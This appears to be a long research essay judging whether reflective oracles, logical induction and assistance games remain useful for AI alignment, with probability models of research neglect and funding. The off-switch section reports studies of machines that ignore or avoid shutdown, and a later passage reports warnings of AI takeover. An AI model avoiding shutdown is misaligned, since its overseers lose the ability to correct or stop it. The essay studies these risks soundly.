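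The outcome can also depend on other agents that choose in the same way. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player would lose, so the only consistent oracle makes both players choose heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Agents built this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and each Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. Game theorists usually specify the players separately from the rest of the world and assume that they can randomize. Here the players are ordinary programs within the world, and their randomness comes from the oracle.

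### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule. Such players learn to predict each other and approach a Nash equilibrium if each initially gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to guarantee because each player's strategy depends on their beliefs about the others.

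*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player considers only a list of strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also on the list, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer on the list. Adding that reply changes the other player's best reply, which has to be added too, and so on. Before 2016 researchers knew only small lists that avoided this problem, and several impossibility theorems showed that no list could have certain attractive properties at once.

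The 2016 solution is to use every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. This class includes all ordinary computable strategies. It also includes the best replies to beliefs about the whole class, because the oracle can answer questions about programs that use it. The drawback is that an ordinary computer can only approximate these best replies. It can do so because Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is "limit computable", meaning that a program can print guesses at the oracle's answers that become as accurate as one likes, but without ever indicating how accurate they are so far. The program builds partial oracles that cover more queries at finer precision, and it backtracks whenever it reaches a dead end.

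A grain of truth is not enough for players to reach a Nash equilibrium if they do not know which game they are playing. Suppose that in matching pennies one player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads, losing two rounds in three. If the second player is nearly certain that showing tails leads to zero reward forever, they will never try it and never discover the mistake. The paper's main theorem concerns players who use Thompson sampling, which means they pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act for a while as if it were true. These players explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium even in a game they do not know at the start.

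The 2016 paper's solution was incomplete. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain that it concentrated on Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer had asked about players who always choose what looks best. As a result, it "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to the original problem. The 2025 paper formulates and proves one. Two of its four authors, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, had also co-written the 2016 paper.

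### Reflective AIXI and its relatives

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain another AIXI. Reflective AIXI gives a reflective oracle to both the agent and the environments, so the agent can consider environments that contain other agents like itself.

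Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call reflective AIXI "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)", mainly because its oracle is limit-computable, so one can run an approximation of the agent, stop it at any time and get a provisional answer. Nobody has shown anything as good for the original AIXI. Their main reservation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it implies about an agent that improves itself.

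Wyeth and Hutter also examined a simpler alternative, which applies Solomonoff induction to the agent's actions and observations together. This can fail in an environment that repeats each action back to the agent. If an adversary chooses the actions, the predictor may never learn that the next observation will match the action. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic rules, but Wyeth and Hutter thought this was unlikely to work for rules that involve chance.

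*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns both kinds of rule. One example is the rule that every even bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, with nothing known about the odd bits. A rival predictor can follow this rule on the even bits and copy the main predictor on the odd ones. With the oracle, the rival is one of the hypotheses the main predictor considers, which limits how far ahead the rival can get over the whole sequence. If the main predictor kept giving the correct even bits too little probability, the rival's lead would grow past that limit. The argument needs the oracle because without it, a hypothesis that copies the main predictor may not be among those the main predictor considers.

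Reflective oracles have also helped researchers develop an agent that is uncertain about its own future actions. The agent was proposed in 2023 without specifying beliefs under which it would consider its own best policy possible. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct such beliefs.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, mostly by researchers at Google, extends self-prediction to agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, an agent of this kind can cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice, whereas standard game theory recommends betrayal. The agents need to consider worlds that contain agents like themselves, which raises the grain of truth problem again. The paper solves it in two ways.

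One solution extends reflective oracles so that agents can start with different beliefs and plan indefinitely far ahead. But when a program might never halt, the oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily, which distorts the agents' predictions in a way unrelated to how simple each hypothesis is. The other solution is a new oracle that answers questions only about the prediction model the agents share. It leaves the missing probability out, but all the agents must start with the same beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The researchers present it as an alternative with its own drawbacks. Like the 2015 oracle, it relies on being allowed to answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold.

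The paper compares its agents to today's AI models, which also predict both their own output and their observations. A neural network trained on records of agents predicting one another gives an answer without an infinite regress. But the paper leaves open whether ordinary training can produce the reliable predictions that its theorems guarantee.

### Prices on unproved statements

Logical induction addresses uncertainty about the logical consequences of what one already knows. A mathematician may be 90 percent confident in a conjecture, but ordinary probability theory requires certainty about all such consequences.

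Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that no arithmetical formula can define an ideal probability function, one that gives 1 to every true statement about whole numbers and less than 1 to every false one. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. When they replace truth with provability, a formula can define the probabilities, but a program still cannot compute them.

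A logical inductor avoids this obstacle by becoming accurate only gradually. On each day n, it gives every statement φ a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1, treated as the price of a share that pays \$1 if φ is true. A slow process proves more and more theorems over time. Traders buy and sell shares, and their holdings have a possible value for each assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time (a standard definition of efficient computation) can exploit the market.

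This one condition has many consequences. For example, the prices of a statement and its negation must eventually add up to \$1. Suppose they are 70 cents and 50 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for \$1.20 and will owe exactly \$1, whichever is true. If such mispricing continued, the trader's profit would grow forever at no risk, which the condition rules out.

The market's prices also have to reflect patterns before the proofs arrive. For example, an endless list of programs might all return 1, but only after running for longer than the age of the universe. If the price of "this program returns 1" stayed at 70 cents, a trader could buy shares all along the list, while limiting how much it had at stake at once, and earn 30 cents on each as the proofs came in. The prices therefore approach $1 about as fast as someone can write the statements down.

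Garrabrant and colleagues proved in 2016 that a program can compute such prices. Each day the program combines a growing list of traders into one, caps their losses and looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot gain more than a tiny amount. These prices exist because the traders have to change their orders smoothly as prices change. The same smoothness lets the program price statements that refer to their own prices, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly lower than that, the statement would be true and traders would buy, while at a higher price they would sell. Over a series of such statements the price settles at 50 cents, much as the reflective oracle settles on a fair coin.

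A program can compute each day's prices, but they become fully consistent only in the limit, which no program can compute. Logical induction is therefore compatible with the result of Mercier and colleagues, who show that ingenuity alone could not have solved the problem.

### Market-based agents

Logical inductors assign probabilities but do not make decisions. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer described a "boundedly rational inductive agent", which faces an endless series of choices. Hypotheses compete for control of each choice by recommending an option and predicting its reward. The agent has to keep testing hypotheses that predict more than it expects to get, and they lose influence if the rewards fall short. This agent is the clearest extension of logical induction's central idea to a new problem. Demski was at MIRI at the time, but Oesterheld and Conitzer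 were not.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, two University of Warwick researchers further from the original circle, propose AI systems in which many small agents bid for the right to act (*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, 2025). The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, collects any reward and sells the right to the next bidder. At equilibrium, an agent's bid reflects the reward it expects from acting and reselling. The researchers prove that such a market can reproduce the calculations of a simple neural network, though it would learn differently. They also suggest using markets to train language models to reason.

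They cite logical induction and the 2023 agent as evidence that markets are a good model of reasoners with limited resources. But their algorithm comes from an older line of work that began with John Holland's classifier systems and later produced Eric Baum's "Hayek machine". Without logical induction, the paper would lose a supporting argument but keep its algorithm intact, a difference that citation counts don't show.

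### Assistance games

A machine that pursues the goal it is given will keep pursuing it even if the person described it badly. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed assistance games as a remedy. In these games, the person and the machine receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the person act. The researchers showed that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, whose state includes the machine's current beliefs about θ.

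An example from Russell's 2019 book shows why it matters that both sides know they are playing this game. Harriet values paperclips at 49 cents and staples at 51 cents. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and her robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. On her own she would make two staples, worth \$1.02. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth \$45.90, when 50 of each would be worth \$50. Harriet does better to make one of each, which is worth two cents less but shows the robot that she values the two almost equally. In the game's solution, she makes one of each whenever her value for a paperclip is between about 44.6 and 55.4 cents, and the robot interprets her choice accordingly. A robot that assumed she was making the item she valued most would misunderstand her choice.

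### The off switch and its critics

The best-known application is a game about shutting the machine down. The machine can carry out a plan, do nothing, or propose the plan and let the person switch it off. If U is the plan's value to the person, and doing nothing is worth 0, a person who never makes mistakes will allow the plan only when U is positive. Letting the person decide is then at least as good as the alternatives:

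$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

Suppose a machine assigns a plan a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. On average, acting at once is worth 2 and deferring to the person is worth 6. A machine that was certain of the plan's value would gain nothing by deferring.

But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 40 percent. If the machine gives the plan a 95 percent chance of being good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so deferring is better only if e is below 5 percent. In this example, the machine should defer only if the person is less likely to make a mistake than the plan is to be bad, so the maximum acceptable error rate falls as the machine becomes more confident in the plan.

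Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object to earlier versions of the game. One version treated irrational people as trying to make things as bad as possible for themselves, and its machine never learned anything about the person's preferences. In their version, the person sends the machine comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The machine fits a statistical model to these and then decides whether to defer. It can learn how the person ranks the recipes but not exactly how much better one is than another.

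Analysis of the off-switch game confirms that a machine has to be uncertain about the person's preferences if it is to leave its off switch alone, and that the person has no incentive to lie. Uncertainty is not sufficient, though. In 2018 Ryan Carey described cases in which programmers give the machine mistaken assumptions about which goals are possible. If the machine's list of goals omits the right one, it can become confident in a wrong one and then ignore an instruction to shut down. In 2024 Andrew Garber and colleagues, including Russell, showed that a machine may sometimes avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational, if each can see things the other cannot.

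These objections show that assistance games alone do not guarantee that people can switch a machine off. They do not refute the original theorem, which assumes a rational person and a correct description of the machine's uncertainty. The 2024 result weakens the conclusion, but it is a good sign for the research program that the result came from within it.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings, because the machine has to plan while considering every goal the person might have. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley published AssistanceZero, which they tested in the building game Minecraft. A person has a house in mind, and the assistant helps build it without seeing the design. There are more than 10^400 possible designs, too many to consider one by one.

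AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts what the person will do next and what reward each action will bring. The search can then compare an action that helps under many possible designs with one that helps a lot under a single design. AssistanceZero did better in the Minecraft game than assistants trained by imitation or standard reinforcement learning. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

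Assistance games have led to a trained system that helps real people build Minecraft houses, while neither logical induction nor reflective oracles has produced a system of this kind. Minecraft houses are still an easy case, because the goal is a fixed arrangement of blocks and a wrong block is easy to remove. The experiment shows that assistance games can be practical, but it does not test whether a very capable machine would accept being switched off.

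### Applying the test

| | Users outside the original circle | Work that an alternative could not do | Earlier neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracles | Yes, but closely connected | Yes, in theory | Probably |
| Logical induction | A few | Yes for unproved statements, no for market-based agents | Little sign of it |
| Assistance games | Yes | Not yet shown | No |

Reflective oracles come closest to an awakening. In their history of the grain of truth problem, Wyeth and colleagues go straight from the 2016 paper to their own, which suggests several quiet years. The Google team, which had no reason of loyalty to use a MIRI formalism, called reflective oracles a "landmark" construction even while proposing a rival. But Hutter co-wrote three of the four recent works, and Cole Wyeth co-wrote two and was a mentor on the fourth. Hutter had also listed the grain of truth problem as open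 in 2009, and Leike helped solve it while at Hutter's university. The revival is real, but it is largely the work of one established school of theorists, who took up a tool that suited their own problems. Four works are also far fewer than the 21 citations in four years that van Raan required for even his weakest awakenings.

The test gives different results for different uses of logical induction. No other method here gives computable probabilities to unproved statements with comparable guarantees. Levine, a mathematician who had no part in creating it, recommends it to other mathematicians, though that doesn't mean they use it. Logical induction received a large grant in 2017, an extension in 2023 and citations from outsiders in 2025, which looks more like a small, steady following than a long period of neglect.

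Of the three, assistance games have the most outside users, including Benavoli and colleagues in Dublin and Lugano, but they were never dormant, since critics and supporters have published on them every few years since 2016. The obvious alternative, which the leading developers already use, is to train a model on people's feedback about its answers. Assistance games may give a machine better reasons to ask questions and accept correction, but nobody has shown this with a leading model on everyday tasks.

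Of the four meanings of "dead", "refuted" and "superseded" apply to none of the three formalisms. "Abandoned" describes what MIRI did with logical induction and reflective oracles when it gave up its agent foundations team in 2024, although researchers elsewhere continued the work. "Unused" fits all three if only commercial AI systems count. Assistance games are the best candidate for a formalism that was waiting for an enabling condition, because AssistanceZero depends on a search and learning method that DeepMind published a year after the formalism appeared. The recent work on reflective oracles needed theorists with a problem that the oracles could solve, but it didn't need new hardware or data.

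## How long to wait before calling a formalism dead

Commercial AI systems still use none of the three formalisms, about ten years after they appeared. How much this should lower one's confidence in them depends on how long valuable formalisms usually take to be recognized, which nobody knows. If it usually takes decades, ten years without use is weak evidence against a formalism, but the formalism is also unlikely to be ready soon.

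### The evidence in ten silent years

Let p be the chance, before any waiting, that a formalism is valuable, meaning that it would eventually help people align real AI systems. Let S(t) be the chance that a valuable formalism is still unrecognized after t years. Suppose that a worthless formalism never wins recognition. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the formalism is valuable after t silent years is

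$$\frac{p\,S(t)}{p\,S(t)+1-p}$$

The term pS(t) is the probability that a formalism is valuable but still unrecognized at time t, and 1 − p is the probability that it is worthless and so never recognized. The rule is simpler in terms of odds, because the odds that a still-unrecognized formalism is valuable are the prior odds times S(t).

The simplest assumption about S(t) is that a valuable formalism has the same chance of recognition every year until it succeeds. S(t) then falls by half with each median wait m:

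$$S(t) = 2^{-t/m}$$

A formalism with a 20 percent chance of being valuable has odds of 1 to 4. If the median wait for recognition is 5 years, only a quarter of valuable formalisms are still unrecognized after ten, so a decade without recognition lowers the odds to 1 to 16 and the chance to about 6 percent. If the median is 15 years, 63 percent are still unrecognized and the chance falls only to 14 percent. With a median of 30 years it falls to 17 percent, so a decade without recognition is little evidence against the formalism.

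These inputs are illustrations, not estimates. Here is the chance that remains after ten silent years for other starting points:

| Starting chance | Median wait of 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| 20% | 6% | 14% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 39% | 44% |

After ten years of silence, someone who initially gave a formalism a 50 percent chance and expected a short wait is still more hopeful than someone who gave it 20 percent and expected a long one. Those ten years therefore can't settle an argument between people whose initial estimates were far apart.

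Worthless ideas sometimes become fashionable, but this barely changes the estimate. If a tenth of worthless formalisms would have won some recognition by now, the 6 percent in the table rises to 6.5 percent.

The assumption that the yearly chance of awakening is constant matters more. In van Raan's physics data, lightly cited papers that had slept five years longer were about a third as likely to awaken. If that whole decline came from valuable papers awakening and leaving the pool, their median wait was about three years, and a decade of silence would cut a 20 percent chance that a paper is valuable to less than 3 percent. But a formalism in agent foundations may have a few dozen potential readers, compared with thousands for a physics paper, so I would not apply that figure to formalisms.

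A missing enabling condition is a reason to wait longer. Landauer's paper had to wait for devices that did not yet exist, and those years were no evidence against it. The waiting period should therefore be counted from when the condition arrives, and it may then be short. A defender who thinks advanced AI is the missing condition for alignment formalisms can say that this period has barely started.

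Most people will also be unsure about the median wait. Someone who considers 5, 15 and 30 years equally likely should end up with about a 12 percent chance that the formalism is valuable. If it is valuable, the chance that its median wait is 30 years has risen from 33 to 47 percent, because a formalism with a 5-year median would probably have succeeded already. Defenders can therefore reasonably expect longer delays as the years pass, provided that they also become less confident in the formalism's value.

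### Silence with a deadline

Unlike most mathematics, alignment has a deadline. The chance that recognition comes within the next three years is the chance that the formalism is valuable multiplied by 1 − 2^(−3/m), where m is the median wait in years. For the example that started at 20 percent, that chance is 2.0 percent with a median wait of 5 years, 1.8 percent with 15 and 1.1 percent with 30.

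No other median wait raises the figure much. The highest is 2.2 percent, with a median of about seven years. If waits are short, a valuable formalism would probably have succeeded by now, and if they are long, it is unlikely to succeed in the next three years.

The argument that important ideas take decades to gain recognition is a good answer to a critic who gives up on a formalism after ten years, but it also implies that the formalism will probably not be ready for the AI systems of the next few years. Someone who wants a formalism funded because AI is coming soon needs a different argument, such as a specific reason to expect results soon.

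Three years matches the period in a warning by Paul Christiano, who reviewed logical induction for Open Philanthropy in 2016 and co-wrote the 2015 paper on reflective oracles. Opening a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within that time, meaning that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he compared anyone trying to stop them to an individual trying to stop the US military. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months".

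In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the same month, Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. According to Patel's summary, he also believes that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. These are one person's judgments and are hard to check in advance, but Christiano knows both the formalisms and the technology well and had just joined OpenAI's board.

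In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's effects to arrive more slowly. They think its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier statement of this view from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that in some fields where safety matters, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

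If the worry is how hospitals and similar institutions use AI, a theory that matures in 2040 could still shape that use. Slow adoption is less reassuring in Christiano's scenario, where people might be unable to compete with a system trained entirely inside a data center. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether AI must be widely adopted before it becomes dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

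We can put both views into the calculation by making the deadline uncertain too. If the deadline also has a constant yearly chance of arriving, with a median of D years from now, then a valuable formalism wins recognition before the deadline with probability D/(D + m). Here is the chance that the formalism from the earlier example is both valuable and in time:

| Median time to the deadline | Median wait of 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
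|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| 10 years | 3.9% | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| 30 years | 5.0% | 9.1% | 8.3% |

The chances differ by less than a factor of two within any row, but by a factor of four or more within the columns for longer waits. People who disagree about a formalism may therefore learn more by comparing their expectations about AI than by comparing historical examples, as the exchange between Yudkowsky and Manheim suggests. Christiano wants the leading companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. In the table, a pause long enough to move the deadline from 3 years to 10 would roughly double the formalism's chances.

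### Counting attempts instead of years

Calendar years may be the wrong unit now that AI systems can solve mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. Suppose AI makes mathematical work ten times as fast, and recognition of a formalism depends only on such work. The next three years would then bring as much progress as thirty years used to. In the example that started at 20 percent, the chance of recognition within those three years would rise to 6, 10 and 8 percent for median waits of 5, 15 and 30 years respectively, removing most of the disadvantage of belonging to a slow field.

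But faster work also makes a lack of results stronger evidence against a formalism. If AI systems spent those three years on a formalism with a median wait of 15 years and produced nothing useful, the chance that the formalism is valuable would fall from 14 percent to below 4 percent.

The speedup helps only where progress depends on new mathematics. That may be true of logical induction, whose known algorithm is far too slow to use. Assistance games need an experiment on a leading model, which takes computing power and a developer's cooperation. Reflective oracles need a user with a practical problem for them to solve, and more theorems won't necessarily attract one.

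Attempts are a better unit than years for judging whether a formalism is dead. An attempt here means that someone competent tries to use the formalism on a specified problem and reports what happened. Suppose a valuable formalism would succeed in a fair attempt 70 percent of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds that the formalism is valuable by 0.3, as much as 26 silent years would with a median wait of 15 years. Even ten years in which nobody tries the formalism provide little evidence about its value.

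AI reduces the effort an attempt takes. Levine reports that the project that checked the cooperation proofs by computer also built an automated pipeline that writes such proofs for pairs of programs. Finding out whether a new pair will cooperate may no longer require a logician each time.

AI systems might also search the literature for neglected ideas worth revisiting, but so far they are poor judges of research. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing would score that high about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

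A judge that is right 60 percent of the time isn't worthless. Its approval would raise a formalism from 14 percent to about 19, and approval from a judge that is right 77 percent of the time would raise it to about 35. (Comparing two proposals is not quite the same as judging one, so this is only a rough guide.)

A deeper problem with using such a test to find neglected work is that it rewards agreement with experts, and a sleeping beauty is by definition something most experts have passed over. A model that matched their labels perfectly would overlook the same ideas. To measure whether a model can spot neglected ideas, we would have to give it only what was known in, say, 1975 and ask which ideas later succeeded, but a model trained on the history already has the answers in its training data. For now, AI is more useful for making attempts than for judging which ones are worth making, because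 a computer can check a proof but can't check a hunch about what is promising.

### Communities that settle too early

Silence about a formalism is also weak evidence against it if people stopped studying it because of an early verdict. Once everyone has left, even a valuable formalism is unlikely to be recognized, so each further year of silence adds almost nothing to the case against it. The departure of MIRI's agent foundations team in 2024 may have had this effect slightly, although researchers elsewhere continued the work.

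The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied how communities settle on the wrong answer. He works in network epistemology, the study of how social networks affect the beliefs that people acquire, pass on and abandon (Zollman 2025). In his best-known model, each researcher chooses between an established method that works 50 percent of the time and a new one that works 50.1 percent of the time, without knowing that the new one is better. In each round, researchers run 1,000 trials of the method they currently prefer, then use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

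The important assumption is that nobody uses a method they think is worse. Suppose a researcher starts with a belief about the new method equivalent to having seen two successes and two failures. If only three of the next ten tries succeed, the researcher's estimate of its success rate falls from 50 percent to 5/14, or 36 percent. The researcher then goes back to the established method, so no new results come in to correct the estimate. If the whole community sees those ten tries, everyone may abandon the new method at once.

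Zollman found that communities in which each researcher talks to only two neighbors are slower to agree, but more often agree on the better method. News of an unlucky run spreads slowly, so someone is usually still testing the new method when better results arrive. He concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", or disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends. Stubborn researchers can also provide this diversity, but researchers who are both stubborn and isolated may never agree.

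Zollman's historical example is the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacterium well. In Zollman's account, the study was so widely believed that researchers abandoned the bacterial theory for decades, until Warren and Marshall revived it.

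Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested this story by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid, so there was hardly anyone left for Palmer's study to mislead. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons had found that cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid seemed to help, and many doctors had come to blame stress.

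The search leaves out papers in other languages, but it is much better evidence than the anecdote. Radomski and colleagues also doubt that the mechanism has another good historical example, because a widely read result attracts criticism as well as belief. Scientists still neglected the bacterial theory of ulcers for too long. Šešelja and Straßer point out in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that neither of the two main theories had been severely refuted before 1954. A paper that Palmer cited had already warned about the stain, so a careful reviewer in 1955 could have found the flaw without new experiments.

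*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran Zollman's model with other numbers and found that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard. With six researchers, the sparse network's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the new method worked 51 percent of the time, and vanished at 53 percent. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the sparse network always found the better method, while the fully connected network found it 99.12 percent of the time. But the sparse network took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected one.

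Agent foundations resembles the narrow range of cases where Zollman's effect appears, in that it has few researchers, little data and no easy way to tell a good approach from a slightly worse one. It differs from the model in that each use of a formalism doesn't produce a clear success or failure. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that real communities can't tell which version of the model they resemble, and that nobody should use it to recommend less communication. Less communication also slows convergence, which makes it a bad choice for a field with a deadline.

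They accept that some temporary disagreement helps, since that result holds across many versions of the model. Researchers can better maintain it by collecting more evidence and sometimes testing the method they don't favor. For alignment, that means paying someone to make an honest attempt with a formalism most of the field has given up on.

### When to try again

Gwern Branwen's essay *Timing Technology* discusses how often to return to an unpopular idea and why people who correctly predict a technology so often fail to profit from it. In the 1980s, researchers at MIT's Media Lab foresaw much of what became ordinary life on the internet, but few got rich, because they were some years early and others arrived at the right moment. Engineers imagined virtual reality in the 1950s, long before anyone could make a good enough screen. Branwen concludes that even people who are right about an idea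 can rarely tell when the conditions are right for it to succeed.

The essay borrows Thompson sampling, a method from the mathematics of repeated choice. At each turn, one picks an option at random, with a probability equal to the current chance that it is the best one. Options that keep failing come up less and less often but never disappear. By the estimates mentioned earlier, agent foundations had eight of about 600 full-time posts in technical AI safety. A funder using this rule would give it that share if they thought it had a 1.3 percent chance of being the best approach.

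Thompson sampling suits problems where one gets many turns and can measure the results. Alignment may offer few turns, and exploring helps only if there is time to use the findings. A funder who agrees with Christiano should therefore explore less than the rule prescribes, and one who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues can follow it more closely.

*Timing Technology* also suggests that investors retry a failed idea at growing intervals, for example after 2.5 years, then after another 5, 10 and 20. This limits losses on bad ideas without ever ruling out a good one. Logical induction appeared in September 2016, so its retries would fall around 2019, 2024, 2034 and 2054. The 2024 date happens to coincide with MIRI's decision to part with its team. The next retry, in 2034, is far too late for anyone who expects a crisis within three years.

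The essay also suggests trying again whenever computing costs fall tenfold, which fits formalisms better. The equivalent for a formalism would be the cost of a serious attempt. If AI cuts that cost tenfold every year or two, the reviews should be just as frequent.

The essay lists dozens of companies that succeeded with ideas that had failed before and leaves out the ideas that failed every time, a survivorship bias it partly acknowledges. A startup also finds out fairly soon whether customers will pay. Someone who revives a formalism may work for years without comparable feedback, so the case for repeated attempts is weaker unless each one has a clear test.

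### Four levels of support

Arguments about whether a formalism is dead are often about decisions whose costs differ by a factor of several hundred. The cheapest option is keeping a clear record, followed by re-examining the formalism occasionally, funding one researcher, and funding a full team.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a given level of support adds 2 percentage points to the chance that a formalism is recognized within three years. A 100-hour review, about as long as Dewey spent on MIRI's agenda in 2016, takes a twentieth of a working year. It is worthwhile if a successful formalism would be worth more than 2.5 years of one person's work on other alignment research. That threshold rises to 150 years for a single researcher supported for three years, and to 1,200 for a team of eight over the same period, which is equivalent to two years' work by the whole field.

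The assumption favors the options that take less work, since a review alone is less likely to produce a success than a team. A formalism that solved a central part of the alignment problem might well be worth more than 1,200 years of other work. But most formalisms are meant to do less, and their defenders should say which part of the problem they expect to solve before asking for a team.

For nearly any formalism with correct theorems, it is worth recording what it was for, what people have proved, where they got stuck and what they tried. MIRI's unpublished research is a warning, because nobody outside MIRI can learn even from its failures. Levine's public repository of open problems and research agendas in the mathematics of AI safety is a better model. Its first problem is to find how long a proof two programs must be able to search for before they will cooperate. The entry includes a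 small first computation, for two specific programs, that a newcomer or an AI system could run.

If AI systems work out how to align their successors, as Christiano hopes, written records of a formalism may matter more than a team working on it. Those systems could use a formalism that researchers had stopped studying, as long as someone had written it up properly. Computer-checked proofs would be especially useful, because neither people nor AI systems would have to take them on trust.

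Whoever re-examines a formalism should have no stake in the result. Branwen quotes the virtual reality entrepreneur Palmer Luckey, who said researchers seldom publish the conclusion that their technology is useless for now because it would mean they should not have a job for 20 years. The people who gave up on a formalism have a reason to keep rejecting it, because reviving it would show they had been wrong.

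A single researcher preserves the knowledge that papers leave out and can make new attempts at the formalism when something changes. This requires funding that lasts more than a year at a time. With three one-year grants, the researcher would have to look for money every year, and a search like that interrupted Demski's research in 2024.

A team makes sense when there is a specific obstacle, a reason to think several people could remove it in time, and a test that would show whether they had. The team then needs freedom to follow its plan for a while, because someone who reconsiders at every step never follows any plan far enough to learn whether it works. *Timing Technology* makes this point about long projects in general.

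### Dates and events

A fixed waiting period is easy to enforce because a funder can schedule a review for 2028 without anyone having to agree on what counts as progress. But that date may be unrelated to when the conditions the formalism needs are in place. A 2028 review would be a year late if an enabling condition arrived in 2027, and it would find the formalism as neglected as before if the condition still hadn't arrived.

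A verdict can avoid this problem by naming an event that should prompt reconsideration. For Polanyi's theory of adsorption, a note to reconsider if the theory of molecular forces changed could have saved about twenty years. For ulcers, the event could have been the finding, widely discussed by the late 1970s, that acid treatments controlled the disease without curing it.

It would be sensible to revisit logical induction if someone develops a version of the algorithm with a practical bound on how long its guarantees take to hold, or if there is a commercial need for AI agents to estimate what unfamiliar programs will do. Reflective oracles deserve another look if developers find that groups of trained agents mispredict one another in ways that the theory describes. Assistance games deserve one if developers can use them to train a capable general model at a reasonable price. AssistanceZero's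 success in 2025 was arguably an early sign that this is getting closer.

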